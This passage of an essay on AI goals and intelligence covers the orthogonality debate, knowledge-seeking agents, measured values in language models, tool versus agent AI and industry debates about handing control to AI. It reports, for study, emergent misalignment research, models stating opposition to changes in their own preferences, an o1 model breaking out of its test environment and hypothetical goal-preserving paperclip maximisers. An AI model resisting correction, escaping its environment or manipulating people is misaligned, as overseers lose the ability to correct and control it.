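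For as long as the competition lasts, an agent that pursues intelligence as a means can behave exactly like one that pursues it as an end. In the earlier example of the agent with 100 steps, the two did the same thing for the first few rounds. A patient paperclip maximiser could keep improving itself until it had no rivals left, and only then make paperclips. The essay grants that the behaviour can be the same, but replies that the important question is whether the agent's motives hold up as it reflects and meets things it did not expect. That question is reasonable, but separate from whether the paperclip maximiser loses the race.

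Selection doesn't always favour more intelligence, either. One reader of the essay pointed out that ants thrive without being clever, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few very intelligent ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with people to control the world, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. This is true of ants, but it doesn't settle what would happen among machines. Thinking uses energy and time, and once an agent is intelligent enough for its circumstances, the benefits of more intelligence may not justify the extra energy and time.

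The essay itself describes another possibility as the crux. An agent with a crude goal might get far enough ahead to stop everyone else from competing, and then no rival could punish it for keeping its goal. The essay answers that keeping that position would be very hard, because the agent would have to repair itself, control its own copies and anticipate threats it could not fully model. These tasks would take intelligence, but they don't require the agent to value intelligence for its own sake.

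Both sides cite human beings as evidence. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet they invented contraception, monasteries and particle accelerators. According to the essay, this shows that crude drives broaden as intelligence grows, and it does make it harder to believe that a trained mind will keep exactly its original goal. But people's goals have diverged. Some devote their lives to chess, others look after stray dogs, and few have made greater intelligence their highest aim. The human case therefore fits Taylor's position better than Land's.

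Even if minds that serve intelligence did win, it would not follow that they ought to, just as bindweed overrunning a neglected garden doesn't show that gardeners should want bindweed. The essay does not promise a future that is good for people, but it suggests that a universe of richer understanding and agency could have value without them. That suggestion needs an argument about value, which the outcome of a competition doesn't provide.

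The essay lists observations that would count against its argument. These include models that keep their literal training targets even as their concepts change greatly, and agents with narrow goals that routinely beat agents pursuing intelligence. It reports no experiments on either.

### Agents that want only knowledge

A mathematical example shows that a machine could value something close to intelligence for its own sake. Laurent Orseau described a "knowledge-seeking" agent in 2011, for worlds without chance events, and Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter extended the idea to worlds with chance events in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). The agent forms its beliefs as AIXI does, but it receives no reward from outside. It values a history h, meaning everything it has done and observed, by how much the history has changed its beliefs:

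G(h) = Σ w(ν | h) × log₂( w(ν | h) / w(ν) ), summed over every environment ν

Here w(ν) is the probability the agent gave to environment ν at the start, and w(ν | h) is the probability it gives ν after the history h. G is the information gained, in bits. The agent chooses the course of action with the highest expected G.

In the toy case used earlier for AIXI, three environments had starting probabilities of about 76, 19 and 5 per cent. An observation that ruled out environment A left B with 80 per cent and C with 20. By the formula, this observation is worth 2.07 bits. An observation that instead proved the agent was in A would be worth only 0.39 bits, because the agent already thought A was likely. A test that would settle whether it was in A is therefore worth 0.79 bits on average. Watching a coin land is worth nothing if the coin is fair in all three environments, because the outcome,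 though unpredictable, gives no information about which environment the agent is in. The agent therefore has no reason to keep watching coins.

So knowledge can be a final goal. The agent seeks it for its own sake, not in order to build bridges, and would open the gates of a dam if the flood were informative enough. This is what the orthogonality thesis predicts, since a designer wrote the formula and could have written another. Nothing about the agent suggests that an intelligent machine *must* want knowledge. The agent also doesn't become more intelligent, if intelligence means skill in using what one knows. It has unlimited computation and reasons perfectly from the start, so it learns more about its world without ever changing its method.

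### Whether the risk argument uses two meanings of "intelligence"

Land and Taylor disagree with Bostrom about what intelligence does to goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object instead to how others use his thesis. They set out the usual argument that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity as two premises and a conclusion:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
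- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, at a higher level. The premise about goals, the orthogonality thesis, concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without questioning it. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the word changes meaning between the premises. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't fix this, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only one part of the mind.

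They try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout. But people can reflect on their goals, and they sometimes revise them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think it over and stop. It is unclear why a mind better than ours at everything would be unable or unwilling to do the same.

Müller and Cannon then test the argument using only the instrumental sense of intelligence. AlphaGo threatens nobody, because its model covers nothing beyond the Go board. To become dangerous, such a machine would have to consider things outside the game, such as the fact that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A dangerous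 machine would seem to have to think like the general, and they see no reason why such a machine would not also question its own goals.

As an example, they imagine a vastly improved Go program. The risk argument assumes that the program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. The argument also has to assume that the program could not arrive at the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that one shouldn't stab people because it hurts them. They find it arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought and rule out the second.

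Müller and Cannon consider two further assumptions that might rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover by reflecting. They reply that people who warn of extinction can then only mean that it is bad by their own standards, and ought to admit it. The second is that the machine might realise its goal is wrong but lack any motive to change it. Müller and Cannon ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. This seems to overlook the more important possibility that a machine with no *moral* motivation could still be strongly motivated to win at Go.

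They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument of this form, though they acknowledge they could be mistaken. They also think highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that the risk argument requires only instrumental intelligence. He takes up four possible reasons why a superintelligent machine might keep a harmful goal, which Müller and Cannon had listed and dismissed.

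| Possibility | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It is unable to reflect on its goals | No, because a superintelligence can do whatever people can |
| It is able to but would not | Uncertain, and perhaps a matter of design |
| It would reflect but never revise its goals | Nearly right, apart from some special cases |
| It would revise its goals but not act on the new ones | No, because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

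His case depends on the third row. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it would judge the change by its present goal, choosing whichever goal would lead to more paperclips. That will nearly always be the present one.

The exceptions are odd. In one, Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser then rewrites its own goal, because that produces the most paperclips.

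The Go program's supposedly missing thoughts have a similar explanation. A program can consider a claim without accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon consists of green cheese, and it would reject the idea because it is intelligent. It could also consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If utility means games won, the claim is false, because the killing is assumed not to change the number of games won. If utility means pleasure minus suffering, the program may well agree with the claim and still not care. The line that Müller and Cannon found arbitrary separates thoughts that are relevant to winning from thoughts that are not.

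This answer is good for a machine with one clear final goal, but less convincing for a machine with several. People often change one goal by judging it against another, as when a smoker quits in order to see her grandchildren grow up. Häggström takes this flexibility to be a symptom of confusion about what we want, not a sign of greater intelligence. But a neural network trained on human writing could be just as confused. Reflection would then shift some of its goals towards whichever of its other goals were strongest, and those might not be the ethical ones.

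Häggström also leaves open the possibility of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. For this to make a superintelligence behave well, objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and learning them must compel it to act accordingly. He is sceptical of this combination, which he calls a tall order, but cannot rule it out. He admits that his reasoning here is partly circular. When a colleague asked why the machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, he replied that a machine that saw this would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. That reply assumes that stable final goals are possible.

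Even a superintelligence that followed the true morality might not spare humans. If that morality told agents to create as much pleasure as possible, the machine might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström pictures a reflecting machine's goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. If it could settle at nearly any point, the orthogonality thesis is right, and if it could settle at only one, the moral realist's hope might be right. In an intermediate case with a few dozen such points, designers would have to start the machine near a good one. Taylor's position would fit in this middle range.

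### Dropping the word

Anyone who suspects that the concept of "intelligence" is causing the trouble can try to argue without it, as the philosopher David Chalmers does in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts from a specific capacity, such as the ability to design AI systems. If systems that are better at this can design systems that are better still, the capacity may keep growing. If it is correlated with other capacities, such as scientific reasoning or persuasion, those will grow too. The argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence, but it does need evidence that the capacities are correlated.

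One can restate the risk argument in the same way. Machines may become far better than people at designing software, predicting events and persuading others, and a machine with all these abilities could have a goal that is harmful to people. In this version, no word changes its meaning between the premises. The remaining question is whether one of these abilities, or another that must come with them, would make the machine give up the goal. Müller and Cannon could answer that moral reflection must come with them. But they would have to show that a machine that reasons well about ethics also acts on its conclusions, which is the subject of the dispute with Häggström.

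Benthall objects that a lack of data would hold back a self-improving machine. This objection still applies after the change of wording, because it was already about one ability, prediction. Someone could accept everything Häggström says about goals and still agree with Benthall that the machine would not become powerful enough to act on them.

### Values in trained models

None of these arguments has much bearing on the AI systems that people have built. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb values and knowledge from the same text. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will very probably write something like "wrong", since that is what people write. He says that a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible will never suggest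 using human flesh as the raw material.

Heylighen adds that a machine needs values to think at all. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, and no computer could work out how useful each would be. Some filter has to pick out what is relevant, and in language models that filter comes from human writing and carries human values. A pure paperclip maximiser would have no such filter and would get stuck listing possible obstacles, from hurricanes to nesting birds.

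A filter is necessary, but it needn't contain human ethics. Heylighen's example of an impossible search is chess, with about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, yet Deep Blue beat the world champion with a single goal and some rules of thumb about good positions. A paperclip maximiser could likewise use rules of thumb about factories. Heylighen reports no measurements, and at least one earlier result fits his argument poorly. Human writing contains many villains as well as people who disapprove of them, and in Hoscilowicz's test even the models trained only to predict text usually endorsed behaviour such as deception when the prompt encouraged it.

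Some people go further than Heylighen. In a short LessWrong post, Vendrov reports that Davidad, a researcher who once took the risk of extinction from AI very seriously, now thinks that models are picking up a natural concept of the Good and that current ones would become even better by improving themselves. Davidad's view is close to the moral realist's hope in Häggström's paper, but it is one informed person's opinion and needs measurements to support it.

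In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. They showed language models of different sizes many pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, and asked which outcome they preferred. They then looked for a score for each outcome that would predict a model's choices. Such scores predict choices well only if the model has few circular preferences.

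The more capable models were more consistent, and the chance of finding such a circle fell below 1 per cent in the largest ones. One would expect roughly this from Taylor's argument about consistency, although the study measured capability by MMLU, a multiple-choice test that depends on stored knowledge as well as reasoning. The scores of the more capable models were also more alike. These models expressed stronger opposition to future changes in their own preferences, as Häggström's reasoning about paperclips would suggest, though a model that states such a preference in a questionnaire may not act to resist a change.

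The growing similarity is the result that comes closest to Land's convergence or Davidad's, but a more ordinary explanation is that large models learn from much the same text and their developers then train them to behave in much the same way. Some of the shared preferences are also hard to see as insights into the Good. According to the fitted scores, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which presumably nobody at OpenAI intended.

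A model's apparent preference may not be stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested survey-style measures of models' cultural values and preferences and found that the answers shifted a good deal with the format of the questions. A forced choice between two outcomes can make a model appear to have a firm preference when it has hardly any.

One way to test whether values *could* vary freely is to change one model's values while leaving its abilities roughly as they were. This is a better test than comparing large models with small ones, which cannot answer the question because nobody in such a comparison is trying to vary the values. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) ran something like this test, partly by accident, in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives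 code with security flaws, with no warning about the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

Training on 6,000 pieces of bad code probably did not change the model's intelligence much, so the result suggests that a model of roughly the same ability can have noticeably worse values. That supports the weak form of the orthogonality thesis and counts against any strong link between knowing a great deal of human writing and behaving well. The result fits the strong form less well, because changing one narrow habit also changed the model's answers on unrelated subjects. The hostile answers did not appear when the researchers used the same flawed code but had the user explain that it was for a computer security class. The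 model's values evidently depended on how it interpreted the examples, which is the sort of entanglement between beliefs and values that Taylor describes.

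## From 2016 to 2026: what builders want general capability for

The people who build a model have their own goals, whatever goals the model ends up with after training. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, says he told investors that it would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Recalling the pitch in a conversation at Stanford University, he said that people were quite confused but that he meant it (McDowell 2026).

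In this plan intelligence is both an aim and a means, because DeepMind's researchers would work on solving it in order to solve everything else. James Manyika, a Google executive who interviewed Hassabis for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, describes Hassabis's ultimate goal as using AI to solve problems in science. According to Fortune, AI attracted Hassabis as a way to understand the mind and the universe, which sounds more like wanting knowledge for its own sake. A machine could serve either purpose without wanting to be intelligent.

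Hassabis was also betting that developing a general method first would lead to cures for diseases sooner than working on the diseases directly. IBTimes UK quotes him comparing DeepMind to the Apollo programme and reports that he meant to solve intelligence with "general-purpose learning machines". The comparison is a bit generous, because it is much harder to tell when someone has solved intelligence than it was to tell when Apollo had reached the Moon.

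DeepMind's record gives the bet mixed support. AlphaGo's successors AlphaZero and MuZero learned many different games, and Google DeepMind says they were later used to compress YouTube videos and discover more efficient computer algorithms, which are not obvious uses for a game-playing system. But AlphaFold, which earned Hassabis a Nobel Prize, is a specialist in protein structures, and DeepMind built it without first solving intelligence.

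### When a general system pays

Suppose a general system costs 200 to build, and a specialized system for any one purpose costs 10. A hospital with five purposes should buy five specialized systems for a total of 50. At 20 purposes the costs are equal, and beyond that the general system is cheaper.

The general system can pay for itself sooner if nobody knows which purposes will arise. Suppose the hospital expects 15 out of 50 possible purposes to arise. If it knew which 15, it would buy specialists for 150. If it doesn't know and has to be ready for all of them, it needs 50 specialists for 500, and the general system is much cheaper. The hospital could instead order each specialist when the purpose arose, but it would have to wait for each one. If each wait costs it 5, the total cost per specialist is 15, and the general system is cheaper from the fourteenth purpose on.

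General systems also have continuing costs. One may do each job slightly worse than a specialist would, and somebody has to check that it is fit for each new use. If these drawbacks cost 2 per purpose, the hospital saves only 8 each time it does without a specialist, and it needs 25 purposes to recover the 200. The table leaves out any cost of waiting.

| Drawbacks per purpose | Purposes needed to break even |
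|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 8 | 100 |
| 10 or more | never |

Halving the price of the general system would halve the numbers in the right-hand column but would not change the last row. A builder who wants to sell a general system therefore has to worry about quality and testing at least as much as the initial expense.

General systems are difficult to test because engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, and a system meant for every condition has no normal conditions to test. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes this point as part of its discussion of "generality debt", or relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. For example, a hospital that orders a system to read chest X-rays has to specify beforehand how many missed tumours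 it will accept, but if it already has a general model, it can start using it on X-rays before anyone has considered that limit.

The hospital's calculation leaves out the risk of misuse. An X-ray reader can't help someone write malicious software, but a general system might, and the harm would fall on the software's victims. Buying general capability can therefore make sense for each buyer even when it is bad for society as a whole. Bengio and colleagues suggest reducing such dangers by limiting an AI's knowledge to one field, but this gives up the generality the buyer was paying for.

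### Whether a tool is enough

A system may not need goals to serve a buyer's many purposes. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The software scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the driver the best one. She can follow it, change the settings or reject it, and the software has no goal that tricking her would serve.

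Karnofsky described tools and agents as each working in two steps. A tool calculates which action would score highest on some measure, then explains the result to a person. An agent makes the same calculation, then carries out the action. The dam program described earlier would be a tool if it printed its table of plans and left the engineer to open the gates. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, and that "tool AI" should be the default picture of advanced systems.

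*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by Gwern, quotes this proposal at length and argues that it will lose to competition. The "want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure to build agents comes from users, who rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver, for example, wants to reach her destination and would be happy to get there without driving.

People are also slow. If a trading program takes one second to choose a trade and a supervisor takes another second to approve it, no improvement in the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. A firm can remove that limit by removing the supervisor. Gwern adds that supervisors may stop being useful. When people and chess programs began playing as teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, humans made more and more of the decisive mistakes, including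 clicking on the wrong square.

The essay's more ambitious argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they arrive can stop once the answer is clear, while a trial with a fixed number of patients has to continue. Likewise, a neural network that can choose which data to study, how long to calculate and which outside databases to consult should learn more from the same resources. Gwern also argues that an agent can do at least as well as a tool because it can always refrain from acting, provided it has enough data to learn when to refrain.

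That argument uses the word "action" rather broadly. A system that picks the next X-ray to study makes a choice, but that choice gives it no reason to resist being switched off. Language models got much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything outside it. A system can also do more than give advice without being free to do whatever seems best. Trading programs already buy and sell without a person approving each trade, but within tight limits.

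The economic argument has held up better. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues were describing general agents as the focus of the leading AI companies. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, attributes this focus to business sense and user demand. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and cites an incident in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. The incident is good evidence that a model may complete a task in ways its developers didn't expect, but weaker evidence that the model wanted anything beyond finishing the task.

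Karnofsky's separation has another weakness, which *Tools want to become agents* points out. Suppose a mayor asks a tool for the best plan to prevent floods, using everything the city has. That includes pumps, money, engineers and the tool itself, which may be cleverer than all the engineers, so the best plan could well be to let the tool run the flood defences. The tool hasn't deceived the mayor, and she can refuse. But if its plan is the best one, she has to explain to the voters why she accepted a worse one.

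### Services without a single agent

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that people would build agents but denied that a superintelligence had to be one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictured a growing collection of AI services, each of which performs a kind of task, such as translation. Developing a new AI system is also a set of tasks, which other services can perform. The collection is generally intelligent because it can produce whatever service it lacks. Drexler made this point on a slide in his January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, where "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

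For the failing bridge, one service might read the inspection records and another predict the loads, while others propose repairs and check the proposals for faults. An engineer would choose among the remaining proposals. If no service could predict corrosion in salty air, the development services would train one. Each round of development could make the next faster, much as in Good's intelligence explosion, but no machine would need, or have any reason, to rewrite itself.

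Drexler also draws a reassuring conclusion from the orthogonality thesis. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, then a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one page in the next ten seconds. Such a system would have no use for more resources or a longer life, just as the earlier agent with fewer than 40 steps had no use for self-improvement. But the same report warns that services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

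Language models have since weakened one of Drexler's arguments. He had expected separate systems for separate services, and thought that combining all their abilities in one agent would be more complicated. Then a single model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. By 2023 Drexler accepted that this undercut his argument significantly, but not decisively. He also accepted that people would probably build general agents, though he still saw no compelling value in them.

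He also noted that a general model can fill a narrow role, so an organisation could run many limited services on one model. That seems right, but the limits would no longer come from a lack of ability. A specialist translation model cannot design a virus, whatever its instructions. Only training, instructions and permissions stop a general model working as a translator from doing so, and the operator can change the instructions and permissions in a minute.

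People might also want separate advisers. *AI as IA* describes someone with one superintelligent adviser for money, another for health and another for ethics, who asks the ethical one to help balance what the others recommend. Erler and Müller leave open whether such narrow systems could coexist for long before somebody built a general one. Even if they could, the arrangement would be awkward, because the person would be asking a machine to help balance money against health, which is most of what it means to decide how to live.

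### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would pursue no goals. It would have two main parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty in their results. The system could help scientists, support research on safer superintelligence, and check actions proposed by other AI systems.

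Suppose an agent proposes using a chemical to clear algae from a lake, and the Scientist AI estimates a 3 per cent chance that it will kill the fish. If the town has set a limit of 1 per cent, the system blocks the plan. More data and computing power should improve the estimate, but the limit reflects how much the town cares about its fish, which cannot be learned by studying the lake.

The design also addresses the worry, raised by Genewein and colleagues, that a system trained to predict well might manipulate people into being predictable. A published forecast can change an election, for example. Bengio and colleagues would have the system make its predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that influencing real voters would not make those predictions more accurate. Its training objective should have a single best solution, which the system approaches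 as it gets more computing power. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power. Any system people could actually run would be an approximation, and experiments would be needed to find out how badly it might go wrong.

Users pose a harder problem, as Bengio and colleagues admit. Someone could ask the system how to achieve a goal, carry out the first step, report what happened and ask again. With enough repetition, the person and the system together become an agent, and a short program could replace the person. Bengio and colleagues would use technical safeguards, security and law to prevent this. Their proposal gives good reason to think that superhuman understanding doesn't need goals of its own, but whether such a system stays without goals depends on who has access to it. Gwern's point about competition applies here too, because users who automate this loop will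 often get their results first.

### What the companies say they want

Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that it had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. The company did not say in the announcement what the superintelligence would be for. This is probably the purest case of builders pursuing intelligence as an end, with safety as the only condition.

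Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was more specific in July 2025, when he promised a "personal superintelligence" that would help each user pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with a central system directed at automating all valuable work. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would always serve people, stay within limits and concentrate on particular problems such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. His tone had changed considerably since the year before, when he suggested at a conference that people think of AI as "a new kind of digital species", as Axios reported in *AI optimists crowd out doubters at TED* (2024).

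Zuckerberg and Suleyman both present superintelligence as a means, but they differ about who chooses the ends. In Zuckerberg's version, each user does. This works well when users' goals don't conflict, but if two users want the same house, each has a superintelligence helping to outbid or outwit the other, and somebody has to set the rules. Suleyman's version builds in more of a purpose from the start, but he still has to explain who decides for humanity when people disagree, for instance about whether the clean energy should come from a reactor near their homes.

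Such statements are partly advertising, and contracts may be a better guide to a company's aims. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that OpenAI publicly defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports they cite, OpenAI and Microsoft privately agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A machine could meet that condition by being extremely good at one task, such as selling advertisements.

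### Whether general intelligence is a good aim

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think researchers should stop using AGI as their guiding goal. They object that the shared term hides disagreement about what people are trying to build, and that it makes choices about values look purely technical. They count the Legg-Hutter measure as an example, which is partly fair, since choosing which environments count for more is a choice about what matters. They also argue that luck and money often decide which goals the field adopts. They recommend pursuing many specific goals instead, chosen with help from other disciplines and from the people the systems will affect.

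They do not entirely rule out the reply that better definitions of AGI would be enough. But they think people like AGI as a goal largely because it offers the field a single vision, which they oppose. They also think the word would keep attracting hype however carefully anyone defined it. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

People disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI. But the suggestion has the advantage of naming an end. We can then ask whether a system has done anyone any good. It might not have, even if it passed every test of general intelligence.

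The insistence on specific goals is harder to accept, because it gives up the advantage that general systems have when nobody knows which purposes will arise. One of the paper's own examples supports this objection. For decades researchers neglected the neural networks behind today's AI, while industry invested in expert systems. Those systems had specific and useful goals, but neural networks proved far more general. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this history as a warning against everyone backing the same approach, and it supports that conclusion much better than it supports setting specific goals.

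Some people want greater intelligence to exist whether or not it benefits humans. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, has argued since 2023 that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not try to prevent it. In a 2025 interview he gave a four-step argument: no single authority decides for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

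If all four steps are right, succession is likely, but none of them implies that it would be good. Sutton treats that as a separate question, and suggests that people could see intelligent machines as their offspring and take pride in them. However, parents are usually proud of more than their children's ability. If their daughter became a highly skilled swindler, they might acknowledge her brilliance but wish she were less capable.

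Bengio and colleagues mention two reasons for wanting more intelligent AI to replace humanity. One is that this would be a natural next stage of evolution. That reasoning has the same gap as Land's argument from competition, because what wins need not be good. The other is to value intelligence highly and human flourishing little. Nobody can refute such a basic preference, but it becomes less attractive when "intelligence" means only skill at reaching goals. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for a machine that experiences nothing, and such a machine could spend a billion years counting sand with great skill. Someone who finds that future worthless probably values understanding, enjoyment or beauty, and hopes that intelligence will bring them.

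### Who chooses the ends

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued about a milder kind of succession, in which people stay but machines make more of the decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who said it was a common view inside the AI company Anthropic that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

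Proponents of handing control to AI start from examples like driving. They argue that once self-driving cars demonstrably cause fewer deaths, people should drive less, and insisting on human control begins to look irrational or even unethical. Critics fear a slippery slope. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

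Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. He thought automating tasks could save many lives, but that some uses might have to slow down or stop, especially when AI builds the next generation of AI without enough supervision. Axios, which had published the original report, stood by it.

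The public positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei using the same words about handing governance to AI. Amodei complained that some rivals repeat slogans without changing their products. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he listed "AI should be just a tool" as one of these slogans. Suleyman sided with Amodei on this. Five days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

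Many who expect a handover don't welcome it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation a "silent consensus". In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that a man at a large AI laboratory told her rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option once superintelligence existed.

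Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but many tasks involve some governing. Suppose an AI system designs two cancer drugs. One adds fourteen months of life on average but causes constant nausea, and the other adds nine months without it. A more intelligent system might find a third drug that is better in both respects, so nobody would have to choose. Until then, which drug a patient should take depends on what she wants to do with the time, and that can't be determined from the trial data.

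Driving is similar. A self-driving car can be safer than any human driver, but a passenger still has to name the destination and someone has to set the speed limit. A superintelligent traffic system could predict how many people would die on a town's roads each year at 30 kilometres an hour and at 50, and how much time the higher speed would save. The townspeople would still have to decide how many deaths the saved time was worth, or let the system decide for them.

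## From 2019 to 2026: whether knowledge counts as part of intelligence

A traffic system needs both facts about a town and skill in reasoning to predict deaths on the town's roads. Psychologists have long treated knowledge and reasoning as different strengths. In 1943 Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the ability to use what one has learned.

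A puzzle by Cattell's student John Horn shows the difference. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear one shoe each. Half of the others are barefoot, and the rest wear two shoes each. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who remembers school algebra can call the number of one-legged patients x and calculate x + 2 × (100 − x)/2 = 100. A child who hasn't learned algebra might notice that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, since half wear two and half wear none, and reach the same answer. But the child still has to know what "half" means, and *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that many tasks need both abilities.

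The two abilities change differently with age. According to *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence*, reasoning and memory decline faster and faster as adults age, while vocabulary grows until they reach their sixties. Yet people strong in one ability tend to be strong in the other. *Fluid cognitive ability is a resource for successful emotion regulation*, a study of 60 younger and older adults, found a correlation of 0.51 between the two.

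That sample is small, but much larger studies also connect the two. Elliot Tucker-Drob and colleagues analysed data on 5,566 Americans and 3,320 Swedes, some of whom took repeated tests over 18 years. The people whose fluid abilities declined most also gained the least knowledge, according to the Max Planck Society's *People with less memory loss in old age gain more knowledge*. Extra knowledge therefore makes up for lost fluid ability less often than psychologists had assumed.

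One possible explanation is that people have to learn whatever they know, so a large vocabulary is a sign of having learned well. The evidence about causes is less clear. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* reviews eight studies that followed children and teenagers over time, and the studies had inconsistent results on what predicts growth in crystallised intelligence.

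*Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice* cites evidence that verbal ability and factual knowledge correlate almost perfectly in people. The imaginary system that reads and writes fluently but stores few facts would therefore be unlike almost anyone who takes these tests. Machines need not follow this pattern. A programmer can copy an encyclopedia into a program in minutes, which doesn't show that the program learns well.

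### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that AI researchers were wrong to judge machines as they judge people. He gives chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and could probably learn much else. A chess program, however, may owe its skill entirely to its programmers.

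Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The measure takes account of the system's priors, meaning what it knows before it starts on a task, and its experience, meaning the practice it then gets. It also takes account of generalisation difficulty, which is how far the test goes beyond anything the system or its developers have met. In simplified form, each task contributes this much to the score:

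(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

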